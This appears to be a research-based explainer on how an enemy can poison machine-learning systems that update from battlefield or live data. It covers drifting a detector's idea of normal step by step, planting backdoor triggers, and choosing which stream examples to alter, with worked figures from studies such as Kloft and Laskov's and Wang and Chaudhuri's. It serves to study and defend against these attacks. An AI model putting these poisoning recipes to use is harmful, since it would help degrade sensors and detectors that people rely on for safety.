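# How an enemy can manipulate military systems that learn from battlefield data

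## How a military system learns in the field and how the enemy enters the loop

Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it, or want to, for jobs such as separating threats from harmless traffic on radar, recognising vehicles in drone footage and classifying ships by their sonar signatures. Engineers usually train a model (the mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction), test it and then deploy it without further training.

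In war, a model's training examples go out of date. The enemy brings in a new drone or changes its routes, and a model that did well on last year's recordings does worse on this month's. This makes it appealing to have a system keep updating its model in the field from what its sensors pick up. But the enemy produces much of what the sensors pick up, so it can stage observations, wait for the system to adapt to them, and then exploit the adaptation.

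### The learning loop

A system that learns in the field repeats a cycle of four steps. It records an observation, say a radar track. It attaches a label ("civil aircraft") or some feedback, meaning a signal of how well its last action worked. It adjusts the model accordingly. The adjusted model then treats the next observation differently, and the cycle starts again. In symbols, a common form of the adjustment is

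θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(f(xₜ; θₜ), yₜ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour; x is the observation, y the label, and f(x; θ) the model's prediction. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label, and its gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Each update moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and η sets the step size. An enemy with no access to θ can still change it by supplying x, because every update uses x.

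How much this matters depends on who updates the model and when. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at approval until people replace it with a new version. In retraining between missions, people collect field data, train a new version off the battlefield, test it and then issue it. Observations staged by the enemy can still affect the new version, but only if they get past the people who select the data and their effects get past the people who run the tests. In in-mission learning, the model updates during an operation using data from that operation, possibly without anyone reviewing individual updates.

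Suppose an air-defence sensor flags unusual aircraft by height alone. It keeps an average height for ordinary traffic, 3,000 metres, and raises an alert for any track more than 1,000 metres above or below that. Because traffic changes with the seasons and the war, the sensor updates its average with every track that raises no alert, giving each new track a weight of one tenth. The example is simplified to keep the arithmetic easy, and all the numbers are invented. The weight is heavier than a sensible designer would choose, so that a single flight visibly moves the average.

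The enemy flies a drone at 2,100 metres. The drone is inside the permitted band, so no alert sounds, and the system updates its average to 0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 2,100 = 2,910 metres. The lower edge of the band drops with the average, from 2,000 to 1,910 metres. An aircraft at 1,950 metres would have raised an alert that morning but no longer does by the afternoon.

The enemy did this by flying a drone where the sensor was looking, as enemies do anyway, without breaking into a network or bribing a technician. The update rule worked as its designers intended. The same drone would not have changed a sensor whose parameters were fixed. If the sensor were retrained only between missions, the drone's track would first be stored in a recording, where an analyst might or might not recognise what it was.

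*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on learning systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a civil parallel in industrial plants. Some plants use learned detectors to spot cyberattacks on their controls, and engineers often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. An attacker who mimics the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can make the detector treat a later, real attack as normal.

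### Poisoning, evasion and tampering before delivery

Poisoning means giving a model data that teaches it behaviour the attacker wants. Evasion means fooling a model with a crafted input, without needing to change the model. An enemy pilot who knows about the 2,000-metre edge and crosses at 2,050 metres is evading, which works just as well against a sensor that no longer learns. The drone at 2,100 metres poisoned the sensor because it moved the edge for later flights. If the sensor is still learning, the flight at 2,050 metres both evades and poisons it.

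Analysts usually distinguish poisoning from evasion by timing. Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 for The Forge, an Australian Defence website, places poisoning in the training phase and evasion in the testing phase, with sonar classifiers as an example of poisoning and radars as an example of evasion. Vassilev and colleagues likewise sort attacks by whether they occur in the training stage or the deployment stage. This works well for a frozen model. In-mission learning merges the two stages because each input in deployment is also a training example, so an enemy who can influence the system's inputs can also influence its training.

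Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) argued in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that because a learner that trains continuously changes its prediction function over time, an adversary has an opportunity to shape the change, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect. They did not test this argument on a working system. Their running example was a program that watches a computer network for intrusions. They separated "causative" attacks, which alter training by influencing its data, from "exploratory" attacks, which leave training alone and probe the learner for information. They also distinguished attacks aimed at one particular point from those that seek any error, and attacks that let intrusions through (integrity) from those that cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable (availability).

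*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could make a spam filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because of what it had learned from talking to Twitter users. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's filter, and someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of one family of ransomware until it misclassified the family. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect these cases, consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In all three incidents, the attackers had that control because the systems were continuously updated with what outsiders sent in. The incidents show that poisoning works outside the laboratory, but they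 are less useful for judging how much effort it would take against a military system, because sending an email is much easier than flying a drone.

Poisoning in the field also differs from tampering with a dataset before delivery, which is the problem most writing on poisoning and national security addresses. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, deals largely with public datasets, shared models and other upstream sources. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoner doesn't need to breach a classified system. It may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in, and on a battlefield the airspace in front of the sensor is such a place.

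Poisoning during a mission is harder for the defender to catch, however, because it happens after the system has been tested. Testers have at least a chance of finding poison that entered the model before delivery, but nobody has examined the version that fails in the field. The field attacker can also watch how the system reacts and adjust, whereas an upstream attacker may not know which system will end up using the poisoned material. But the field attacker has to work with aircraft, vehicles and transmitters, which are slower and more expensive than files.

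### Where the enemy's material gets in

An enemy can influence the system most directly through its sensor observations, as with the drone. Learning theory often assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Systems learn in the field because that assumption fails. But the update rule cannot distinguish a real change in the world from one the enemy has staged.

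The enemy can also exploit labels, though this is less obvious. In a battle few people are free to tell a sensor what each track really was, so a field learner is likely to depend on self-labelling, which means training on its own predictions. A system self-labels when it treats a track as ordinary because the track triggered no alert, and the drone's operators benefited from this without touching a label themselves. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker supplies examples and someone else labels them. A battlefield enemy is mostly in this position. They report that clean-label attacks that plant a hidden trigger typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that also control the labels, but rest on more realistic assumptions.

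Feedback on results matters for a system that chooses actions, such as which frequency to jam. Such a system may learn from damage reports, or from whether the target's transmitter goes quiet. The enemy controls the transmitter and can switch it off to give the system false feedback.

A system can also learn from data that other units share. Units may pool their observations or, as in federated learning, train their models locally and send the changes to a server that combines them. Most research on attacks against this kind of sharing assumes that the attacker controls a participant and sends malicious updates through it, which on a battlefield would require capturing or hacking a unit. It would be easier for the enemy to stage a scene for a friendly unit to observe. That unit would then share an authentic update shaped by the staged scene.

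Stored memory is easy to overlook because it can affect what a system does without any change to the model's parameters. Some systems, particularly those that contain language models, look up past records and use them in forming an answer. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes both fine-tuning on operational data and retrieval from stored knowledge in its general picture of an AI system, and Hershkovitz counts retrieval among the routes for poisoning. If the system adds records during a mission, the enemy can use them to alter what it does while its model stays frozen. Because "frozen" describes only the parameters, a buyer would want to ask about the memory separately.

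### What the enemy wants, knows and controls

The enemy's crudest aim is to degrade the system's overall performance. The enemy feeds the sensor a mixture of traffic that makes it alert on everything or on nothing, and the crew switches it off. NIST calls this an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks are usually detectable because accuracy and similar measures fall sharply. But measuring accuracy requires true labels, which are scarce in the field.

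A blind spot is harder to notice because the system fails only in certain cases, such as one type of aircraft or one approach route, and its average performance hardly changes. The taxonomy calls this targeted poisoning, or subpopulation poisoning when the errors cover a whole group of similar cases. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite a proof that no defence can fully rule out subpopulation poisoning.

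An enemy may instead want to plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the model behave as the attacker chose while it otherwise behaves normally. The taxonomy's term for this is a backdoor. Triggers can be physical objects as well as digital marks, and researchers have used sunglasses and earrings to plant them in face-recognition models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. That requirement is easier to meet when a system learns during a mission, because the enemy supplies both kinds of data through the same sensor.

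The last of the enemy's aims is to make the system prefer an action that the enemy is ready to counter. This fits NIST's taxonomy less neatly. It counts as an integrity violation because the system ends up serving the attacker's objective, but the taxonomy describes its poisoning classes in terms of wrong predictions on particular samples and has no separate class for a learned preference for bad actions. Kiribuchi and colleagues similarly object that sorting attacks by system and by goal puts one method under several headings; model poisoning alone has three identifiers.

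What the enemy can do towards any of these depends on its access. NIST's taxonomy has six headings for the capabilities of an attacker, and they look like this when the learner is a military system in the field:

| NIST heading | What it amounts to in the field | How the enemy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Staging scenes from which the system learns | By operating within sensor range |
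| Testing data control | Shaping what the sensors detect on the day of the attack | The same way |
| Label limit (a restriction on the attacker) | The enemy cannot write labels, only choose scenes that the system will mislabel | Applies by default |
| Query access | Provoking a reaction and watching it | Partly, at the price of a flight or a transmission each time |
| Model control | Sending false updates from a participating unit | By capture or intrusion |
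| Source code control | Altering the learning software | Through a supplier, or by intrusion |

The two capabilities that poisoning needs most are therefore the easiest for the enemy to obtain. The enemy's attack budget is the share of the training data it can supply and the resources it needs to do so.

Knowledge of the system is harder for the enemy to get. The taxonomy distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model's architecture and settings, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing, with grey-box attackers in between. The strongest published poisoning methods tend to assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early analysis of a once-standard kind of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the exact training set. It calls this assumption generally unrealistic and suggests that a real attacker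 would use similar data instead. A battlefield enemy is a grey-box attacker, because it knows which data it staged but cannot be sure which of its flights the sensor recorded.

An enemy can try to learn about the system by probing it. Barreno and colleagues noted that an attacker who knows the type of learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, while one who does not may need a number proportional to the whole space of possible inputs. For evasion, recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker could send that many to a cloud service in an afternoon, but would need an air campaign if every query were a sortie and the only reply were whether a radar switches mode or an interceptor takes off.

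### What public sources show about practice in 2026

These risks are greatest for systems that learn during missions, so it matters whether anyone fields them. The usual impression is that most publicly described military systems run models that stay fixed until people update them. Public sources are consistent with this impression but provide only weak evidence for it.

The most detailed account comes from a manufacturer. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, which links radars to defensive weapons. The article says Aegis "learns from every mission", but the retraining it describes happens between missions. Mission data go to the company's AI centre, where specialists analyse them, and the result is a new file of weights (parameters) that helps the radar, for instance, to separate real threats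 from other tracks. Lockheed Martin says this now takes hours instead of weeks. The company and the Navy are also working to move the processing aboard ship, so that learning could become "almost realtime". The article does not say whether a person would then approve each update, and no outside body appears to have checked its figures.

Two weaker sources also suggest that updates depend on people. Latent AI says that most AI on field devices needs a data scientist and a laboratory to update it, though the firm sells tools for updating such models and so has an interest in saying this. The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, lists procedures for rolling out updates among a project's duties, which implies that people roll them out. It also warns that changes to an autonomous weapon can reopen its formal review.

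These sources don't give the number of systems that learn in the field, and armed forces have good reason to keep secret how their sensors adapt. A classified system that already learns in flight would not appear in this material. If the company's account of Aegis is accurate, the time between an enemy's action in front of a sensor and the sensor's response has fallen from months to hours, and engineers are trying to shorten it further.

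## Shifting a detector's idea of normal by small steps

The drone at 2,100 metres moved the sensor's average by 90 metres. If the enemy keeps sending drones, each just inside the updated band, the band keeps moving and no flight raises an alert. This slow-drift attack works on any system that compares new observations with a running average and adds the accepted ones to that average. Radar jamming has long relied on the same principle.

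### Range-gate pull-off

A tracking radar calculates the distance to an aircraft from the time its echo takes to return. To exclude other echoes, it accepts signals only during a short interval, called the range gate, around the time the aircraft's echo is due. After each pulse, the radar recentres the gate on the echo it has just received.

Range-gate pull-off exploits the recentring. A jammer on the aircraft copies the radar's pulse and sends it back, stronger than the true echo and at first arriving at almost the same time. The gate settles on the stronger signal. The jammer then delays each copy slightly more than the last, so the false echo seems to recede, and the gate follows it until the true echo falls outside. When the jammer switches off, the gate is empty and the radar has lost its target. Annulli, in *Range Gate Pull-Off (RangeDeception)*, calls this the most used deception technique.

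The false echo has to move in small steps to stay inside the gate. Suppose, for illustration, that the gate admits echoes within 150 metres of its centre and the radar sends 1,000 pulses a second. A false echo that jumped 3 kilometres at once would land outside the gate and have no effect. One that recedes by 0.3 metres per pulse stays inside the gate and draws away from the aircraft at 300 metres a second, a believable speed. After half a second it is 150 metres from the true echo, and after ten seconds the radar is tracking a point 3 kilometres from the aircraft.

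*Tracking in the presence of range deception ECM and clutter* (1999) describes the trick as common and mentions various ad hoc fixes, and *Active Deception*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, covers the technique and the radar's counters to it. The damage is short-lived because the gate resets once the radar finds the aircraft again, whereas a shift in a learned average stays in the model and affects how the system treats every later aircraft.

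### How far each observation moves the average

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much data a slow-drift attack needs. It studies a simple detector that was popular in network security because it needs little computation. The detector keeps the average of its training points, called the centre, and raises an alert for any new point more than a distance r from the centre. The height sensor is the same detector in one dimension, with its centre at 3,000 metres and r equal to 1,000 metres. Kloft and Laskov assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm and all its training data, and who can add points but not change or delete any.

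They proved that this attacker does best by placing each point exactly at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. A point further out would raise an alert, and one further in would move the centre less. How far each point moves the centre depends on how much weight the detector gives a new point.

Suppose the detector keeps everything it has ever accepted and starts with n genuine points. The first poisoned point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m poisoned points the centre has moved by

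r × [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+m)] ≈ r ln(1 + m/n)

The steps get smaller as the data accumulate, so the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D radii. That number grows exponentially with the distance.

Now suppose that the detector gives weight only to about the last n points. Each new point then counts for 1/n however long the detector has been running, so every poisoned point moves the centre by r/n, and m of them move it by m r/n. With n = 100 and a target shift of 2r, the attacker needs about 639 points in the first case (100 × (e² − 1)) and 200 in the second. The gap between the two depends heavily on how far the attacker wants to go:

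| Shift wanted | Poisoned points needed if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned points needed if it weights about the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 r | 20 | 18 |
| 1 r | 172 | 100 |
| 2 r | 639 | 200 |
| 5 r | 14,741 | 500 |

A long memory protects a detector well against an attacker whose target lies far outside the region the detector accepts, but hardly at all when the target is just outside it. In practice, most targets may be just outside. Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and 20 classes of web attack generated with a standard hacking toolkit. All 20 classes lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the accepted region.

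In that test the shift grew in proportion to the number of poisoned points, as the formula predicts for a detector that discards old data. It grew about half as fast as predicted, because the attacker had to approximate the ideal points with real strings of characters. Even so, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the original training points. An enemy with aircraft would face a similar handicap, since it can't fly every combination of height, speed and heading that the ideal attack might require.

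The rule for discarding old points makes little difference. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored point most similar to the new one, which should keep the data varied and make the attack harder. The shift still grew linearly, and in simulations with many measured features it grew about as fast as under the simpler rules.

A sensor that keeps all its past data adapts too slowly. After averaging a year of tracks, it would need about another year to move halfway to a new pattern, which defeats the purpose of letting it learn. Slower updating limits how fast an enemy can shift the sensor with staged changes, but it also delays the sensor's response to real ones.

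The height sensor has a very short memory. It gives each new flight a weight of one tenth, which corresponds to n = 10, so each flight at the edge moves the average by 100 metres. The enemy flies its first drone at 2,000 metres and each later one 100 metres lower. After ten flights, with no other traffic in between, the average has fallen from 3,000 to 2,000 metres and the lower edge from 2,000 to 1,000. To get this far, the enemy has to keep flying lower as the edge falls. Ten flights at 2,100 metres would bring the average only to about 2,410, and no number of them could bring it below 2,100.

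### The pull of genuine traffic

Ordinary traffic normally does pass in between, and it pulls the average back. Let v be the enemy's share of all observations, and suppose that the rest scatter around the original centre. When the centre has moved by D, each enemy point pushes it r/n further, and each genuine point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two balance when v r = (1 − v) D, which gives

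D = v r/(1 − v)

The fraction v/(1 − v) is the number of enemy observations for each genuine one. An enemy that flies one drone for every four ordinary flights can therefore move the average by at most a quarter of the radius, here 250 metres. Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts, provided the detector keeps accepting all the genuine points.

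The formula can be rearranged to give the smallest share of the data an attacker needs to reach a target D radii beyond the edge, which is D/(1 + D). For the 20 classes of web attack, this was between 5% and 15% of traffic. Kloft and Laskov checked the prediction by simulating the poisoning for one attack that needed a shift of 0.18 radii. The formula put the critical share at 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The edge has to drop by only 50 metres to include the aircraft at 1,950 metres, so the enemy would need just under 5% of the tracks.

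A detector that keeps all its past data drifts towards the same limit as one that discards old points, only more slowly. If the detector has a memory of 100 points and the enemy supplies 20% of the observations, the shift reaches 95% of its limit after about 375 observations, 75 of them the enemy's. When the enemy stops, genuine traffic brings the average back at a similar pace, so the enemy has to exploit the shift soon or keep supplying data to maintain it.

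This analysis assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point, but a working detector would reject some. Kloft and Laskov's longer version, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), drops the assumption. Once the height sensor's average has fallen by a full radius, to 2,000 metres, ordinary traffic at 3,000 metres is at the upper edge of what the sensor accepts. If the average falls any further, the sensor flags that traffic as unusual and leaves it out of the average. Only the enemy's flights then update the average, and each one lowers it by another 100 metres. The formula reaches a full radius at v = ½, so an enemy that supplies half the observations can push the average as far as it likes. The sensor won't recover after the enemy leaves, because it rejects the traffic that would correct it.

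The figure of one half holds when genuine traffic is tightly bunched, but the enemy can need less when it is spread out. Suppose that half the ordinary flights keep to 2,500 metres and half to 3,500. With a share just over one third, the enemy can bring the average slightly below 2,500 metres, and the sensor then starts rejecting the flights at 3,500 metres, which were doing the most to keep the average up. The flights at 2,500 metres can't stop the fall on their own, and when the average drops below 1,500 metres the sensor rejects them too.

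Chance can also push the sensor past the ceiling, because the ceiling is an average and a sensor with a short memory swings widely around it. If the enemy supplies 40% of the tracks and n = 10, the ceiling is 667 metres, and four enemy tracks in a row from there take the sensor past 1,000 metres. If the tracks arrive in random order, such a run occurs about once in every 60 tracks. The enemy need not wait for chance, since it decides when its drones fly.

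Kloft and Laskov assume that operators would notice a runaway. A runaway sensor raises alerts on ordinary airliners, and in their model the operators then restore a safe earlier version and switch learning off for a time. When ordinary traffic is tightly bunched, drift below the ceiling causes no such alerts, which makes it more dangerous than a runaway for an operator who relies on them.

### Why quiet sectors are the easiest to poison

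The ceiling depends on the ratio of enemy to ordinary tracks, so an enemy with a fixed number of drones gets further where less traffic flies. Suppose it can send ten a day past the height sensor, each at the current edge, and that ordinary traffic all flies close to 3,000 metres:

| Ordinary tracks a day | Enemy's share | How far the average can move |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 5% | 53 metres |
| 90 | 10% | 111 metres |
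| 40 | 20% | 250 metres |
| 20 | 33% | 500 metres |
| 10 | 50% | No limit |

Kloft and Laskov thought that having to control 5% to 15% of traffic could be a major obstacle for anyone attacking a busy website. That share would be easier to reach at a sensor on an empty stretch of border, which records little other traffic. Civil aircraft also avoid fighting, so a war removes much of the traffic that would have kept a detector's average steady.

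Giving each sector its own average may make the detector easier to manipulate. Designers have good reason to do it, because normal traffic over a port differs from normal traffic over a mountain range, and a shared average would fit neither well. But a quiet sector's average is based on only a few tracks, so the enemy's ten flights shift it far more than they would shift a shared average based on thousands.

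Busy sectors are also vulnerable during their quiet hours, because the attack depends on the enemy's share of the observations that the detector still uses. A detector that uses only the last ten tracks has dropped the whole day's traffic after ten flights at night. An enemy that sends eleven drones in a row before dawn, each lower than the last, can push the average too far to recover, even in a sector that handles hundreds of flights by day.

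A quiet sector has a drawback for the enemy, because ten unidentified drones stand out more in an empty sky and anyone who looks at the tracks themselves is more likely to notice them. But a sector with little traffic is also an obvious place to save on staff, so there may be no one looking.

### Detectors retrained every week

The height sensor updates after each track, whereas the detector that Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) learns in weekly batches. They used measurements from Abilene, a network with 12 main sites. The data gave the average traffic volume on each of 54 links for every five-minute period, or 2,016 readings per link each week.

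The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. In ordinary weeks, traffic on the 54 links rose and fell together in ways that four patterns described well. The detector learned these patterns from past traffic and raised an alert when new readings departed too far from them. The patterns were directions in which traffic usually varied, so to change what the detector treated as normal, the attacker had to turn those directions instead of moving a centre.

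In the study, the attacker controls one site and wants to flood a route through the network with junk traffic, a denial-of-service attack, without raising an alert. In the week before the flood, the attacker adds smaller amounts of junk, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, along the same route, and varies the amount widely from one reading to the next. PCA bases its pattern of normal traffic on the largest variations in the data, so the retrained detector treats large swings on that route as normal, and the flood fits the pattern.

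A detector trained on clean data missed 4% of floods. When an attacker added chaff that raised traffic on the route's links by an average of 4%, the miss rate doubled, and with a 10% rise it reached 24%. This attacker added more chaff whenever its own site was busier than average. A cruder attack, which switched a fixed amount of chaff on and off at random, was less effective.

The slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues called Boiling Frog, was far more effective. The attacker raised the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks the flood had a 50% chance of getting through. Each week's detector had learned from slightly more chaff than the last, so it accepted an amount that the original detector might have flagged. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, applied a similar idea to systems that estimate the network distance between computers.

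*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the fuller study, evaluated three poisoning schemes. It found that moderate amounts of poison substantially increased the chance of evasion and upset the detector's balance between missed attacks and false alarms. It also proposed a detector that is harder to poison.

The weekly schedule is the most relevant part for armed forces because it resembles retraining between missions more than learning during them. The attacker never touched a detector in use, and the defenders had a week between updates to inspect the data, but in this set-up nobody did. A reviewer who compared each week with the one before would have seen a change of about 5%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth. Comparing the third week with a week from before the attack would have shown the whole rise.

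### Learning from live traffic since then

Later researchers have studied systems closer to those that organisations run. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied industrial control systems, the setting of NIST's civil example, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. The lead author listed Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer, as one affiliation, so at least some people in the defence industry know about the problem.

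*WAPP* (2026), by a team from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, deals with web application firewalls, programs that inspect requests before they reach a website. Most of these firewalls block known attack patterns. The team's system instead learns from live requests what legitimate input to each form field looks like, and blocks everything else. The team first ran it without its safeguards to see how much poisoned data it could tolerate.

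A few poisoned requests were enough to make the learner fail on the username field of a test application. Trained on 990 clean requests, it blocked all ten of the team's attack inputs. With about two poisoned requests in the training traffic (0.2%), it let through an average of 1.7 of the ten. With about five (0.5%) it let through half, and with about ten (1%) it let through all of them. In a pilot run with 800 clean requests and eight poisoned ones, it let through 90% of the attacks and still accepted every legitimate username, so an operator watching for false alarms would have noticed nothing wrong.

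The figure in *WAPP* is lower than the 5% to 15% of traffic that Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed because the two systems learn differently, not because attackers have become 25 times better. Kloft and Laskov's detector takes an average, so genuine data offset the poisoned data. The firewall in *WAPP* learns a list of what each field may contain, such as which punctuation marks. With its safeguards off, a mark that appears in a few malicious requests can get onto the list. Legitimate requests without that mark don't remove it, so they don't limit the attack the way genuine data limit the shift in an average.

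A military sensor could have the same weakness if it stored the lowest and highest ordinary tracks it had ever accepted and treated everything between them, plus a small margin, as normal. A single drone in the lower margin would permanently extend the range downward. Ten thousand ordinary flights afterwards wouldn't narrow it, so the sensor would be as easy to poison in busy airspace as in quiet airspace.

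The team also tested a free-text comment field, where the learner let through three of the ten attacks without any poisoning. Legitimate comments contain the same punctuation as the attacks, so a rule about punctuation can't separate the two. The height sensor would have the same problem in a sector where ordinary aircraft fly at every height. An enemy wouldn't need to shift the sensor's idea of normal there, because it would already include every height.

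With its safeguards on, the system no longer let any attack through on either field, even with 10% poison, but it rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. On a separate dataset, the filters raised the team's score for resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%, with few false alarms on fields with a regular format.

These numbers call for some caution because they come from test applications with generated traffic, and the tipping point below 1% is based on one form field, ten attack inputs and three repetitions. The tests also assumed that the existing firewall had already let the poisoned requests through into the training data, which is the hardest case for the learner. That assumption is more realistic on a battlefield than it may seem, because a drone that stays inside the permitted band gets past the existing check in the same way.

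## Poisoning a classifier that updates on a stream of examples

The detectors in the radar and network examples learn a single category, normal, and the attacker widens it. A classifier learns to separate two or more categories, such as vehicles and clutter (returns from rocks, rain, scrap metal and anything else the crew isn't looking for). An enemy who shifts the boundary between these two can get a vehicle classified as clutter.

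A linear classifier is the simplest kind. It multiplies each measured feature of an object by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive the object counts as a vehicle, and otherwise as clutter. When such a classifier learns from a stream, it adjusts its weights after each example and then moves on to the next. The standard method, online gradient descent, is the update rule from the learning loop with one extra term:

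wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ [∇ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) + ∇Ω(wₜ)]

Here w denotes the weights, x the features and y the label, which is +1 or −1. The regulariser Ω penalises large weights, so each update also shrinks them a little. The step size η, or learning rate, now has a subscript because designers often reduce it as the stream goes on.

### Which examples to change

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, considered an attacker who may change at most K examples in a stream of T. Let f(w) be the share of objects that a classifier with weights w gets wrong. If only the final classifier matters, the attacker's problem is to

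maximise f(w_T), changing at most K examples

If people rely on the classifier while it is still learning, the problem is to

maximise f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T), changing at most K examples

An attack objective summed over the whole stream fits a system that learns during a mission. An objective that counts only the final classifier fits a system retrained between missions, or an enemy who cares only how the system behaves during an assault.

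This attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and every example in the stream, including future ones. The learner's only protection is that it limits every feature to the range from −1 to +1, so a single extreme example can't shift the weights arbitrarily far.

Changing an early example alters the next set of weights, and every later update then starts from altered weights. By the chain rule, the effect on the final classifier is the direct effect on the next weights multiplied by one factor for each update that follows. These factors often shrink the effect, because later examples partly overwrite what the classifier learned from earlier ones. The same change can therefore have a large effect at one position in the stream and almost none at another.

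The height sensor is a simpler example of this. If five enemy tracks at 2,100 metres arrive before five ordinary ones at 3,000, the sensor's average ends up 218 metres lower than before. If the ordinary tracks arrive first, it ends up 369 metres lower. A plain average of the ten tracks would be 450 metres lower in either order.

Even a short stream offers too many ways of choosing K examples to try them all, so Wang and Chaudhuri devised three shortcuts. Their Incremental attack calculates how much a small change to each example would raise the error, slightly alters the most influential one, and repeats this until it has altered K examples. The Interval attack considers only runs of K consecutive examples, optimises each run as a block and keeps the best one. Teach-and-Reinforce places some of the K alterations at the start of the stream, so that the system learns the wrong classifier early,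 and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream so that genuine examples don't reverse the effect. The attacker tries several splits, with between none and three quarters of the alterations at the start.

All three attacks alter features but not labels. Mathematically, this doesn't limit the attacker, because reversing the sign of every feature has exactly the same effect on the update as reversing the label. In the field it might limit the attacker considerably, because whoever labels an altered object will label it by its altered appearance.

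Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on four two-way classification tasks, which included telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and spam from ordinary email. Each stream had 400 examples. The classifier started with weights from a separate clean dataset and, without poisoning, got more than 90% of test cases right. For comparison, they ran a poisoning method designed for training on a fixed dataset, which ignores order, and an attack that only flips labels. The best attack that exploited the order did more damage than either, and the new attacks were highly effective on every task except a synthetic one with two features. Incremental and Interval did best when only the final classifier counted, while Teach-and-Reinforce did best when every classifier along the way counted.

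The attacks poison a substantial share of the stream. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded which positions the Interval attack chose, they let it poison 10% of the stream on the image tasks, 20% on the spam task and 40% on the synthetic one.

The learning rate largely determined which part of the stream the attacks changed. Wang and Chaudhuri compared a constant rate with one that falls as 1/√t and one that falls as 1/t. By the 400th example, the 1/√t rate has dropped to a twentieth of its starting value and the 1/t rate to a four-hundredth. The learner with the 1/t rate was the most vulnerable, and attacks on it mostly changed examples at the start of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that this is because a learner whose rate falls quickly depends heavily on its first few examples. With the other two rates, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier changed examples near the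 end.

A detector that keeps all its past data takes smaller and smaller steps as it learns. Kloft and Laskov found such a detector harder to shift, but it already held a stock of genuine points when the poisoning began, so it had taken its large steps on clean data. A system that calibrates quickly on arrival and then settles down takes its large steps in front of the enemy, who may have watched it arrive. A system that must keep up with a changing enemy can't let its step size fall to almost nothing, and the best time to feed it staged examples is shortly before the assault.

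Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods in which no single classifier depends on a few examples, such as averaging the weights from the second half of the stream so far. They had not tested whether this helps, but Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri later studied defences for this setting.

### An attacker who can't see ahead

An enemy in the field doesn't know which genuine observations the sensor will record in the next hour. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) measured how much less effective an attacker is without that knowledge.

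Their attacker sees each genuine item as it arrives and may replace it with an altered one before the learner uses it. Each step has a cost:

cost = λ × (how far the model is from the one the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker altered the item)

The attacker tries to minimize the total cost over time, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. This is an optimal control problem, with the same form as steering a vehicle to a destination without burning too much fuel. The model is the vehicle, and the altered data is the steering.

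The best way to steer the classifier depends on what data will come next, so the attacker estimates it. At each step, the attacker uses the data seen so far to generate a plausible sequence of future data, works out the best series of alterations for that sequence, and applies only the first. It then repeats the process with one more observation. Chemical plants and cars use the same method, called model predictive control.

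In one test, a learner had to find the centres of two overlapping groups of numbers, −1 and +1, without any labels. It started from −2 and +2, and the attacker tried to push its estimates out to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's loss (lower is better for the attacker) was 3,643 if it did nothing, 1,265 for the planning attacker, which knew only the past, and 1,256 if it knew the entire future.

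An attacker that minimised only the cost of the current step had a cost of 3,372, hardly better than doing nothing. Attackers that planned ahead made large alterations early to move the model close to the target, then needed only small ones to hold it there.

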